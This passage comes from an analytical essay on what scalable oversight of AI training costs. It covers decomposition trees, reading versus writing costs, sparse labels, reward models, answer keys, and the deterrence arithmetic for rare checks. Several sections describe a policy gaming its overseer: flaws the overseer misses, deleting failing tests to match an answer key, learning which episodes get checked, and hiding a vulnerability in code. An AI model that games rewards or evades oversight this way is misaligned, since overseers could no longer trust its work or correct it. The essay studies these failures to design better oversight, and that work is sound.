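Decomposition multiplies calls quickly. Suppose the overseer splits its judgement into $b$ subquestions, splits each of those into $b$ more, and does this to a depth of $d$. The number of nodes, counting the original question, is

$$n = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}$$

If each node uses a share $s$ of the compute of a policy episode, the cost ratio is $k = ns$.

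For example, if $b = 5$ and $d = 3$, the tree has $1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156$ nodes. If each node reasons for as long as the policy does, one evaluation takes as much compute as 156 episodes, and the overseer can evaluate 0.64% of episodes. If each node reasons for only 1% as long, an evaluation takes as much compute as 1.56 episodes, and the overseer can evaluate 64% of them. With another level, the tree would have 781 nodes, and an evaluation, still at 1% per node, would take as much compute as 7.81 episodes.

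Four fifths of the nodes are at the bottom, so short reasoning matters most there. If the 125 bottom nodes each use 1% of an episode's compute and the 31 above them each use 10%, an evaluation takes as much compute as 4.35 episodes. If the upper nodes reason at full length instead, it takes as much as 32.25 episodes.

Only an overseer whose policy is slow can make these savings. If the policy writes 1,000 tokens, 1% is 10 tokens, barely enough to state an answer. If it writes 100,000, 1% is 1,000 tokens, or several paragraphs of reasoning. If it writes 10 million, 1% is 100,000 tokens, more than a whole episode in most of the training runs described above. So when the policy is slow, short nodes are practical, while full-length ones use far too much compute. But short nodes work only if the judgement splits into questions that much easier than the policy's own task.

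### Why reading is cheaper than writing

So far every token has counted equally, whichever model processes it and whether the model reads or writes it. Token counts are a poor measure of relative compute when the overseer and the policy differ in size. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the generator and the verifier separate parameter counts and estimates arithmetic operations as proportional to model size. By that estimate, if the overseer has a tenth of the policy's parameters, the ratio of its compute to the policy's is a tenth of the ratio of their token counts.

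Even within one model, reading and writing use the hardware differently. A model reads a prompt in a single parallel phase, and *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that this keeps the GPU's arithmetic units fully busy. When the model writes, those units mostly sit idle while data arrives from memory.

A server reduces the waste by generating many answers at once. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), it fetches the weights once per step for the whole batch, but it must fetch each answer's stored context separately. That context grows with every token, so the server must fetch more data for the later tokens of a long episode than for the early ones. A token count therefore understates the resources a very long episode uses.

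In measured deployments, models read tokens about twice as fast as they write them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 tokens read and 22,300 written per second on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, a ratio of 2.3. On newer hardware, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 26,156 read and 13,386 written per second per GPU, a ratio of 2.0. Both tests used prompts of 2,000 tokens, and longer prompts would change the figures.

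DeepSeek's own production figures show about the same gap between reading and writing speeds as the LMSYS tests, once cached tokens are excluded. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeats the figures for one day in February 2025, when each machine read about 73,700 tokens per second or wrote about 14,800, a ratio of 5. But 56.3% of the tokens read came from a cache of text that the system had already processed. Without those, the reading rate is about 32,200 tokens per second and the ratio is 2.2.

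### The same overseer at market prices

Developers who rent an overseer pay list prices, which favour reading more strongly. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, a ratio of 5. OpenAI used the same ratio for standard prompts, charging $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra and $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a policy writes 100,000 tokens and that both it and the overseer pay the Opus 5.5 prices. If we ignore the short question that both must read, the policy spends $2.00 to write its answer, and the overseer spends $0.40 to read it. An overseer with the same $2.00 can read the whole answer and have $1.60 left, enough to write 80,000 tokens of its own.

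In general, if the policy writes $L$ tokens, the overseer reads them all and writes $W$, and writing a token costs $\rho$ times as much as reading one, then

$$k = \frac{1}{\rho} + \frac{W}{L}$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives $W = L(1 - 1/\rho)$. The same overseer has a different ratio under each measure:

| Measure | $\rho$ | Cost ratio when the overseer writes 80,000 tokens | Tokens it can write at equal cost |
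|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GPU time | about 2 | 1.3 | 50,000 |
| List price | 5 | 1.0 | 80,000 |

By token count, just reading the whole episode uses up the overseer's allowance. The GPU-time row is the right one for a developer who runs both models on its own machines, since it doesn't pay the list price. The table also assumes that the policy only writes. An agent that repeatedly rereads its growing context has a higher $P$, which lowers the ratio under all three measures.

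Discounts can shift the figure in the price row further. Anthropic halves both prices for work that can wait to be processed in a batch. An overseer at batch prices could read the 100,000-token answer for $0.20 and write 180,000 tokens with the rest of its $2.00. If the policy's episodes can also run in a batch, they get the same discount and the figure returns to 80,000.

Reading costs matter more when an overseer makes many calls. If each node in the 156-node tree writes 1,000 tokens, or 1% of the policy's 100,000, the writing costs $3.12, which is 1.56 times the cost of the episode, as before. If each node also reads the full answer, the reading adds $62.40, bringing the cost of one evaluation to about 33 times that of the episode.

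Caching the answer removes most of that cost. On Opus 5.5, storing the answer for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal reading price, and each later use costs a twentieth of the normal price. The first node then pays $0.50 and each of the other 155 pays $0.02, for a total of $3.60. Adding the cost of writing brings the evaluation to $6.72, or 3.4 times the cost of the episode. Christiano and colleagues made a similar saving in their 2018 experiments by encoding each context only once.

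The overseer could also show each node only its own part of the answer. If the nodes at each of the four levels split the answer, the whole tree reads 400,000 tokens, not counting the short subanswers that nodes pass upwards. That costs $1.60 without any cache, and the ratio falls to about 2.4. But a step can look wrong to a judge who hasn't seen what came before it. Nie and colleagues say this is why they give every check the complete solution.

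### Waiting for the overseer

The ratio can be very different when measured in elapsed time, because calls that don't depend on each other can run at once. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models the time for one call as reading time, which depends on the length of the prompt, plus writing time, which is proportional to the number of tokens written. Writing takes most of the time when answers are long. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that on small devices serving a single user, each extra written token adds at least ten times as much time as each extra read token.

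DeepSeek's production system generated 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. At 20 per second, a 100,000-token episode takes about 83 minutes. Adding machines doesn't shorten this much, because each token depends on the ones before it.

The tree is wide but only four levels deep. With enough machines, all the nodes on one level can work at the same time, so an evaluation takes about as long as four nodes in sequence, plus reading:

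| Reasoning per node | Compute, relative to one episode | Writing time | Time, relative to one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the policy (100,000 tokens) | 156 | 5.6 hours | 4 |
| 1% of the policy (1,000 tokens) | 1.56 | 200 seconds | 0.04 |

The tree with short nodes uses more compute than the policy but finishes in a twenty-fifth of the time. An overseer built from ten calls to the policy takes as long as one episode if the calls are independent and run in parallel, and as long as ten if each call depends on the previous call's answer.

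Developers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second on Opus 5.5, at double the price. An overseer that uses it for everything doubles its dollar cost ratio and may cut its time ratio by more than half.

Whether the overseer's running time matters depends on the training system. If each weight update waits for the scores, that time is added to every step. If the system generates new episodes in the meantime, the delay mostly disappears. The overseer uses the same GPU-hours either way, so a fast overseer can still cost more than the developer can afford.

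### The cost of an overseer that decomposes solutions

Nie and colleagues give a full account of what such an overseer uses. Their system, OSVerify, filters candidate solutions to mathematics problems before a human expert sees them. It works in three stages:

- A model splits the solution in two, and then may split each half again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces counting the whole.
- The model looks at each piece, with the full solution in view, and proposes errors that might invalidate it.
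- A validator, here the same model, judges each proposed error 16 times, and the system takes the share of votes that call it a substantial error.

They measured it on 200 solutions, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. For the average solution, the model proposed about 3.4 errors, and the three stages used these amounts:

| Stage | Tokens read per solution | Tokens written per solution |
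|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 35,400 | 16,300 |
| Proposing errors | 32,400 | 11,400 |
| Validating errors | 15,600 | 76,100 |
| Total | 83,300 | 103,800 |

The validation figures are partly estimates based on the average length of 50 earlier outputs. They also count the prompt for each proposed error only once, although 16 judgements use it. Processing the prompt again for each judgement would add about 233,000 tokens per solution, more than doubling the total of 187,100.

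Nie and colleagues used OSVerify as a filter, but its usage and cost can still be compared with a policy's. If the policy is the same model and writes 6,094 tokens per episode, the average for the mathematics examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, OSVerify uses 31 times as many tokens as the policy and 24 times as much GPU time (assuming that reading a token takes half as much as writing one). At list price, it costs 20 times as much. A developer willing to double its bill could therefore run OSVerify on 3% to 5% of episodes, depending on the measure.

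OSVerify reads only the solution, not the reasoning behind it, so the overseer would use the same amount of compute if the policy reasoned for longer but wrote a solution of the same length. If the policy used 100,000 tokens per episode, the three ratios would be 1.9, 1.5 and 1.2, and the developer could run OSVerify on more than half of the episodes.

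## Choosing which episodes the overseer evaluates

A developer who can run OSVerify on only 3% to 5% of episodes has to decide which episodes to evaluate and what reward to give the rest. Recent experiments suggest that the choice of reward matters at least as much as the choice of episodes.

### Training with rewards on a few episodes

ALBA relied on *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, which Christiano also discussed separately in 2016. In this setting, the overseer scores only some of the policy's episodes, but the policy is supposed to do well on all of them. Each score is called a *label*. The labelled episodes can be a random sample, or the learning algorithm can request labels for particular episodes.

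In Christiano's 2016 example, a learning algorithm that runs $N$ episodes and uses $M$ labels gets the score

$$N + 1000\,M$$

The score is the total compute $NP + MV$ from the previous section, measured in episodes, with one label taking as much compute as 1,000 episodes. For the same performance, a lower score is better. An algorithm that needs 5 million episodes and 5,000 labels scores 10 million, and so does one that needs 1 million episodes and 9,000 labels. At this ratio, it is worth running up to 1,000 extra episodes to avoid one label.

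A policy can still learn from an episode without a label. For example, a robot learns how objects move whether or not anyone scores the result. A language model answering a mathematics question has much less to learn this way, so its unlabelled episodes are useful mainly if the missing reward can be guessed. Christiano suggested giving the learner proxy rewards that are easy to obtain as hints, and relying on them less as training goes on.

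He also suggested running high-stakes tasks more often in training than they occur in use, and scaling their rewards down to match. If such a task comes up ten times as often and counts a tenth as much, its total contribution stays correct and no single episode dominates. One reader objected that the developer would have to know in advance which decisions are high-stakes, and worried that a few evaluations might not contain enough information to determine the true reward, whatever the algorithm.

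### Wei Dai's doubts

Christiano gave the one-tenth rule in reply to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment. Dai then asked whether Christiano had any intuition that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would be competitive with standard reinforcement learning. The rule sets how rarely the overseer must run to keep its compute use manageable, but a policy trained on so few rewards might turn out worse.

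Dai also asked why the scheme needed reinforcement learning at all, since the policy could learn by imitating an amplified overseer if that overseer can already perform at the level the developer wants. Christiano had said earlier that the point was to be competitive, and that he didn't see how imitation could achieve that unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. Another participant argued that finding an action the overseer approves of may take much less compute than reproducing the overseer's thinking.

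A third doubt concerned what the policy would learn to do internally. A policy trained on a simple reward might learn an accurate internal model of it and search for actions that score well. But if the overseer used ten times as much compute as the policy, the policy could fit only a rough model of the overseer. Each candidate action would also take more compute to test, so the policy would test fewer of them and have less capacity left for good search heuristics. Christiano doesn't seem to have answered this, or the question about competitiveness. Reasoning models ease the problem somewhat, because a policy that writes 100,000 tokens can test many candidates, but this also helps it find answers whose faults the overseer will miss.

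### What a fifth of the labels buys

Experiments on mathematics now give a partial answer to Dai's question about competitiveness. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on about 17,000 problems and let the training use the correct answer for only 20% of them. On the remaining problems, most of the methods they compared used majority voting, which treats the most common answer among the policy's own attempts as correct. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

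| Correct answers used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by the paper's method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The paper's method closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between no labels and full labels, while random labels gave almost no benefit. With the smallest model, the method matched full labelling once it had 40% of the answers.

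The method measures how much a label would change the training update. Let $A$ be the list of advantages that a group of attempts would get with the correct answer, and $\tilde{A}$ the list it gets from majority voting. The value of the label is the distance between them, $\lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert$.

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a problem. Five give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and one gives something else. Majority voting gives the five an advantage of about 0.8 and the two correct attempts −1.3, so training pushes the policy away from the right answer. With the correct label, the two would get 1.7 and the other six −0.6. The distance between these two lists of advantages is 5.3, close to the largest possible value of 5.7. If the two had also been wrong, the label would only have cancelled a bad update, and the distance would be 2.8. If all eight attempts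 agreed, every advantage would be zero in both lists, and so would the distance.

Computing this distance requires the true label, so Wang and colleagues predict it with two small classifiers trained on the labels collected so far. The classifiers use the spread of answers, the length of responses, and the model's internal activations. One identifies problems where the majority answer is probably right, and these keep their majority-vote rewards. The other ranks the remaining problems by expected distance. Training uses true labels for the top-ranked problems and drops those ranked lower.

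Dropping those problems seems to matter a great deal. Even a version that selected labels using the true distance scored only 39.5 with the largest model, because it still trained on majority votes for everything else. Random selection and the other simple methods also did better when they trained only on their labelled problems. Each update on a wrong majority vote makes the policy more confident in its mistake, which makes the next vote more lopsided.

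In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much the same thing with a different selection rule. They tracked how often a policy's attempts at each problem agreed with the label, or with the majority vote if the problem had no label, during training. An unlabelled problem counted as reliable if its curve resembled those of labelled problems. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 45.6 on the paper's mathematics benchmarks when trained on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, against 45.5 when trained on 45,000 labelled problems. This is better described as a tie than as the win on every benchmark that the abstract claims, because the fully labelled model was ahead on two benchmarks and level on another.

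Most of that score came from the labels. The 4,000 labelled problems alone gave 43.1, and 1,000 gave 39.4. When Yang and colleagues added 3,000 unlabelled problems to the 1,000 without selection, the best result was 40.0. The benefit of labels also partly carried over to other subjects. With 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects, their method came within a point of training with labels on all 2,000.

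So training on few labels can be competitive, at least for models of this size on problems with one short correct answer. The labels in both experiments were answers from existing datasets, which are almost always right and which the policy can't influence. An overseer judging a transit design is wrong more often, and the policy can fool it. A majority vote among designs also has no obvious meaning.

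Agreement among a model's attempts can replace a label on some less clear-cut tasks. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check factual claims against a document by asking itself subquestions. It fixes which claims will have expert labels before training starts. Only three of its seven rewards need the label. For claims without one, agreement among attempts is used in place of the missing verdict, which helps as long as most attempts reach the right one.

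### A cheap model that imitates the overseer

Instead of relying on the policy's own votes, a developer can train a second model to predict what the overseer would say, and let it score every episode. This is a *learned reward model*. If it costs $R$ per episode, the average cost becomes

$$C = P + R + fV = P(1 + r + fk), \qquad r = \frac{R}{P}$$

leaving out the cost of training the reward model. Suppose the overseer costs ten times as much as an episode and evaluates 1% of them. The reward model runs at the policy's prices, reads each whole episode, and writes only a score. At list prices, reading costs a fifth as much as writing, so $r$ is 0.2 and the total is $1.3P$, against $11P$ with the overseer on every episode.

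The method became practical for deep reinforcement learning in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. A person watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model $\hat{r}$ assigned a number to each moment, and training adjusted it until the sums over the clips predicted the person's choices:

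$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat{r}(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat{r}(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat{r}(\text{clip 2})}}$$

The policy trained on the reward model's scores while people compared new clips of its behavior and the reward model trained on those comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. One simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

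These savings depended on collecting comparisons throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the start of the run, the reward model had no training data on behaviour the policy developed later. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. A developer therefore can't collect all the labels at the beginning, train a reward model, and stop using the overseer.

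In the same experiment, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to label the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Wang and colleagues saw little benefit from a similar rule that requested labels where the policy's answers varied most. A label is informative when uncertainty is high, but the information may not change the update much.

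Work on reasoning models has revived the idea with very small reward models. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) has a model attempt a few problems with known answers, which produces examples of right and wrong reasoning. A classifier trained to tell them apart then selects reasoning on a large set of unlabelled problems, and the model learns to imitate the selection. This classifier isn't trained on the model's later behaviour either, but imitating a selected set is less likely to exploit its mistakes than reinforcement learning against its score would be.

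A developer can also use an existing model instead of training one, and keep its output as short as possible. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) computes a reward from a judge model's score for a single token after the judge has read the policy's reasoning. With a strong judge, this did about as well as rewards from known answers, and it improved as the amount of unlabelled data grew. Combining the two rewards worked best, with gains of 5 to 10 percentage points on several reasoning tasks. The known answers kept the judge's reward stable.

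### One answer key for many attempts

An overseer that works out a task's answer once can use it to score all of the policy's attempts at that task. In the mathematics experiments, one label covered a whole group of attempts in this way. If a key costs $K$ tokens to produce, serves $m$ attempts, and takes $c$ tokens to apply to each, the overseer's cost per attempt is

$$V = \frac{K}{m} + c$$

Suppose the overseer uses 1,000,000 tokens to produce a key and the policy attempts the task 64 times. That is 15,625 overseer tokens per attempt. If the policy writes 100,000 tokens per episode, the ratio of overseer tokens to policy tokens is about 0.16, before counting the tokens needed to compare each attempt with the key. If the overseer instead used 1,000,000 tokens to judge each attempt separately, the ratio would be 10. With only 16 attempts, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's groups, the key takes 62,500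 tokens per attempt and the ratio is about 0.63.

Sharing a key across attempts helps less when the policy's episodes are short. At 5,355 tokens per episode, the average for R1's fine-tuning examples, each attempt's share of the key is still almost three times the compute of the attempt itself, even when 64 attempts share the key. The overseer can reuse the key, though, when the same task comes up later in the run or in training another policy.

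This saving makes the overseer's job harder, because it has to solve the task itself to write an answer key. Scalable oversight usually relies on the hope that judging an answer is easier than finding one. For tasks with many good answers, the overseer can write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain. A rubric for the transit design might include ridership forecasts and a construction budget. The policy will learn to supply both, but the rubric won't cover the oddity in the ridership model that makes the forecast look good, because the overseer wrote the rubric before seeing the design.

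Mistakes in a key also affect every attempt that uses it. If no attempt matches a wrong key, all the rewards are equal and the developer has only wasted the compute. If a few attempts match it, training reinforces those attempts, just as it does after a wrong majority vote. A developer can look for such cases by getting a second key for tasks where few attempts match the first one.

An answer key covers only the result. An agent can match the key even if it deletes a failing test or gets the right number by a method that would fail on the next problem. To find these flaws, the overseer has to look at the episode itself, so it again has to check a sample of episodes.

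### What rare checks fail to deter

Suppose a flaw in an answer gains the policy $g$ in reward when nobody notices it and loses it $L$ when the overseer catches it. If the overseer catches it with probability $q$, the flaw stops paying when

$$qL > (1-q)\,g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L > \frac{1-q}{q}\,g$$

The probability $q$ is the share of episodes the overseer checks multiplied by the share of flaws it finds in those episodes. If the overseer checks 1% of episodes and finds half the flaws in them, $q$ is 0.005, and the penalty must exceed $199g$.

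| Episodes checked | Penalty needed if checks find half the flaws | Penalty needed if checks find every flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1g$ | none |
| 10% | $19g$ | $9g$ |
| 1% | $199g$ | $99g$ |
| 0.1% | $1{,}999g$ | $999g$ |

An overseer that uses ten times as much compute per episode can check only a tenth as many episodes on a fixed compute budget. To deter equally well, it has to be ten times as likely to find the flaw in an episode it checks, which is impossible if the overseer using less compute already finds more than 10% of flaws. Many low-compute checks therefore deter better than a few high-compute ones, except against flaws that low-compute checks almost never find.

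The calculation assumes that the policy collects $g$ on every unchecked episode, which happens when a majority vote or a reward model fills in the missing rewards and fails to detect the flaw. In the simplest form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, unchecked episodes earn no reward. The policy then gains from a flaw only if the overseer checks the episode and misses the flaw, so the share of episodes checked cancels out. If the overseer finds half the flaws in the episodes it checks, any penalty above $g$ is enough to deter them. However, the policy then learns from only 1% of its episodes.

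A reward model trained on the flaws the overseer catches can change the result even more. Suppose it learns to detect 20% of the flaws in the episodes the overseer doesn't check. Then $q$ rises from 0.005 to about 0.2, and the necessary penalty falls from $199g$ to about $4g$. In this example, a weak detector that checks every episode deters far better than a good one that checks 1%, and the overseer's evaluations are most useful as training data for the reward model.

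The model also leaves out how training handles a penalty. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which caps $L$. If 15 attempts earn the same reward and one earns less, its advantage is $-\sqrt{15}$, or about −3.9, whether the penalty is 2 or 2,000. A single flawed attempt that goes undetected and earns more than the other 15 gets +3.9. The effective penalty here equals the gain, but deterrence at 1% requires a penalty 199 times the gain. The developer would have to apply the penalty after the rescaling or train on caught episodes many times, and either could destabilise training.

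A policy doesn't weigh the odds of being caught the way a rational cheat would. Training reinforces the flaw about 199 times, on average, for each time the overseer catches it, so the habit may be well established before the first penalty. A rare flaw may never be penalised. If it appears in one episode in a million, a run of 5 million episodes contains about five cases, and the overseer has about a 2.5% chance of catching at least one. But a policy may generalise from a few penalties and drop a whole class of related flaws, which would make sparse checks work better than the formula suggests.

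False alarms raise the necessary penalty further, from $199g$ to about $249g$ if the overseer also rejects 10% of the sound answers it checks. Penalties that large would also teach the policy to avoid good answers that look suspicious.

The analysis so far uses an average $q$. For a flaw that the overseer can't recognise, $q$ is zero and no penalty works. $q$ can also fall towards zero if the policy learns to tell which episodes the overseer will check. Requested labels have this weakness, because selecting doubtful-looking episodes rewards the policy for making flawed ones look ordinary. Choosing some episodes to check at random, after they have ended, keeps $q$ above zero for any flaw the overseer can recognise.

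### A budget for each action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 experiments on amplification, argues that people focus too much on AI actions that no human could ever understand. He thinks the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could understand given enough time. A developer has to set an oversight budget per action, and that budget determines how subtle a problem the overseer can find.

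Shlegeris expects this to matter most for early models that are powerful but not much smarter than people. If such a model hid a vulnerability in some code, a developer who spent the whole project's budget on checking that one change would probably find it, but may well miss it in the few minutes each change actually gets. Better oversight methods would let the developer find more for the same money. He accepts that the distinction disappears for actions too subtle to catch even with the whole budget.

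The budget per action depends on how many labels training needs. Shlegeris points out that if larger models learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer labels and spend far more on each.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated how much could be spent per label when training a model on tasks with a million tokens or more of context, which are too long for people to read routinely. He thought that after plenty of training on short tasks, a model might plausibly need only 1,000 labels on long ones. A budget of $2 million would then allow $2,000 per label, or about 10 hours of an experienced software engineer's time. That might be enough to supervise the task well without any special oversight technique, although he expected that in practice people would use another model to help. He doubted that anyone had begun labelling with nearly this much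 effort.

A $2,000 label costs 800,000 times as much as an episode that costs a quarter of a cent, but less than 7 times as much as one of the $300 attempts at an Erdős problem. A developer willing to double its bill could label 15% of those attempts.

Greenblatt also proposed training a reward model on both kinds of label. The model could learn first from hundreds of thousands of weak labels, and a second part of it could use 1,000 strong labels to learn to predict the difference between a weak label and a strong one. This should work if the weak labels' errors follow a pattern simple enough to learn from 1,000 cases. In a run of 5 million episodes, 1,000 strong labels cover 0.02% of episodes. Even if they caught every flaw in those episodes, deterrence would require a penalty of about $5{,}000g$, so their value would have to come from what the reward model learns.

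Shlegeris called for careful research on the tradeoff between label quality and quantity, and on how it changes with model size. The mathematics experiments come close to this but don't settle it. Yang and colleagues gained 3.7 points by increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 4,000, and only 2.4 more by increasing it to 45,000. This suggests that a developer with several thousand good labels should look for a better use of its budget than more labels of the same kind. But they compared correct answers with free guesses, and neither they nor Wang and colleagues varied the amount spent on each label.

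Expensive labels are also slow. Shlegeris separates throughput, the number of labels a budget can produce, from latency, the delay before each one arrives, and notes that training on fresh episodes works worse when labels come late. Greenblatt imagined 100 skilled employees each spending five days per label, which would produce 1,000 labels in 50 days. The large agentic run in *Beam Model Technical Report* took about four weeks, and that team would have finished about 560 labels in that time, each describing the policy as it was at least five days earlier.

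## Whether a more expensive overseer judges better

A $2,000 label, or a judge that makes 64 calls per answer, is worthwhile only if the extra money or compute improves the judgement. Researchers have tested this for model judges, mostly on mathematics, where they can check the judge against a known answer or an expert's assessment. The results depend considerably on how the judge uses its compute.

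They also depend on what the judgement is for. Most experiments measure *selection*, in which a policy writes several answers and the judge picks one. Selection doesn't change the policy's weights, so it doesn't train the policy to write answers the judge overrates. When the judge's score is a training reward, every update can push the policy towards such answers, so a judge that is good at selection can still be a poor overseer.

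### What a generative verifier adds

A *direct* judge reads a question and an answer and outputs a number without writing anything. It gives the same number every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning first, and because its wording is sampled at random, its reasoning can differ between runs. A developer can therefore put more compute into its judgement by letting it write for longer or by running it more often.

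In the experiments by Singhi and colleagues, the verifier ends its reasoning with "Yes" or "No", and the answer's score is the average probability of "Yes" over $V$ runs:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_j)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, and $c_j$ the reasoning in run $j$.

Any capable model can do this when prompted, but training greatly reduces the compute it takes. Singhi and colleagues had GPT-4o check a smaller model's solutions with the reference solution in view. They kept the checks that reached the right verdict and fine-tuned the smaller model on them. The resulting verifier matched one that was only prompted, while using up to 16 times less compute. A developer with an untrained judge should probably train it before running it more times.

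Judges do much better in mathematics when they reason for longer. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested judges on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first paragraph containing an error, if any. The judge has to find that paragraph, and its F1 score, out of 100, falls when it misses errors or raises false alarms. An ordinary model with 32 billion parameters scored 45.0 in a single pass. A reasoning model of the same size, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, scored 75.5, while an ordinary model more than twice as large scored 61.2.

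The evidence from general questions is less encouraging. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested R1 as a judge on 300 items, each of which required picking the best of several responses. R1 did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned for judging, and they concluded that long chains of thought don't help general judging much. But R1 wasn't trained as a judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its long reasoning.

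### Why repeated votes level off

Liu and colleagues also built a judge of their own, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, with 27 billion parameters. For each question, it writes down principles that a good answer should follow, criticises the answers in light of them, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. With several passes, the system adds up the scores. The table gives its average accuracy on four tests of choosing the best response:

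| Method | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly sampled pass | 1 | 67.9 |
| One pass that always takes the likeliest next token | 1 | 69.9 |
| Sum of sampled passes | 8 | 70.6 |
| Sum of sampled passes | 32 | 71.0 |
| Sum after a second model discards the weaker half | 8 | 72.0 |
| Sum after a second model discards the weaker half | 32 | 72.8 |

The paper measures its gains from the 67.9 in the first row. But a developer who can run only one pass would use the method in the second row, and 32 votes score only 1.1 points higher than that method. A more conventional judge, built on the same base model and trained on the compatible part of the same data, gained only 0.6 points from eight votes.

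A simple model explains why accuracy levels off as votes are added. If each call were right 70% of the time and errors were independent, a majority of nine calls would be right 90% of the time. In practice, some answers are harder to judge than others. If each call is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the answers and 30% of the time on the rest, the average is still 70%, but a majority of nine is right only about 80% of the time, and a hundred votes do no better. On the hard fifth, taking a majority of nine lowers accuracy from 30% to 10%.

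When the overseer is selecting among answers, the hard fifth limits how much voting can help. It is more dangerous in training, because wrong answers of that type usually pass and the policy learns to produce more of them. With more votes, the overseer would reward them more consistently.

Liu and colleagues also compared running a judge more times with using a larger judge. On one of the tests, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as a single pass by a 671-billion-parameter model. The 32 passes may take more compute than the single pass, because the larger model is a mixture of experts and uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

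The judge that used the most compute did not score highest on every test. On the test whose answers can be checked objectively, the generative judge scored 63.2 even with 32 passes and the second model, while a direct judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model scored 66.7. The direct judge did much worse on some of the other tests.

### Checking each step separately

ProcessBench solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so giving each step its own call takes about as many calls as judging the whole solution eight times. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compared the two for several models. These are the F1 scores for two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, neither of which had any special training as a judge:

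| Method | Calls per solution | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the whole solution | 1 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| Majority of eight passes | 8 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| One pass for each step | about 7.6 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| Majority of eight passes for each step | about 60 | 82.0 | 82.8 |

With about the same number of calls, checking steps separately beat voting for both models. The judge sees the earlier steps but must judge one step at a time, so it can't skip the middle of a solution. Combining the two methods worked best. A direct judge with 72 billion parameters, which its developers had trained on many labelled steps, scored 78.3 without writing anything. Going from 78.3 to about 82 took some 60 reasoning calls per solution, but avoided the need to label steps.

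Extra passes didn't help on every set of problems. On the easiest of the four, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score fell from 83.9 with one pass to 80.3 with one pass per step.

### Checking the critic

Voting has a particular weakness when a flaw is hard to see. Suppose a single call finds a subtle error in a proof only 5% of the time. A majority of 64 calls will almost never report it. But the chance that *at least one* of the 64 finds it is

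$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{64} \approx 96\%$$

An overseer that rejects a proof whenever any call reports an error would therefore catch most subtle errors. But if each call also has a 5% chance of reporting an error in a sound proof, the overseer would reject 96% of sound proofs.

A second model that checks the complaints can fix this. If it throws out 98% of the invented errors and keeps 90% of the real ones, the 64 calls still catch about 95% of flawed proofs but reject only about 6% of sound ones. This approach assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one, which seems right for most mistakes in a proof. For example, a division by zero is quick to confirm once someone has pointed to the line.

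The last two rows of Liu and colleagues' results come from a simpler version of this idea. Their second model is a direct judge that reads a critique and predicts whether it is correct. The system keeps the better half of the critiques and adds up only their scores. Eight passes with this filter beat 32 without it, and the filter adds little compute because it reads the critiques but generates no text. Keeping only the best of the 32 critiques gave 71.5, so pooling critiques helped as well as removing bad ones.

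### Solving again or checking again

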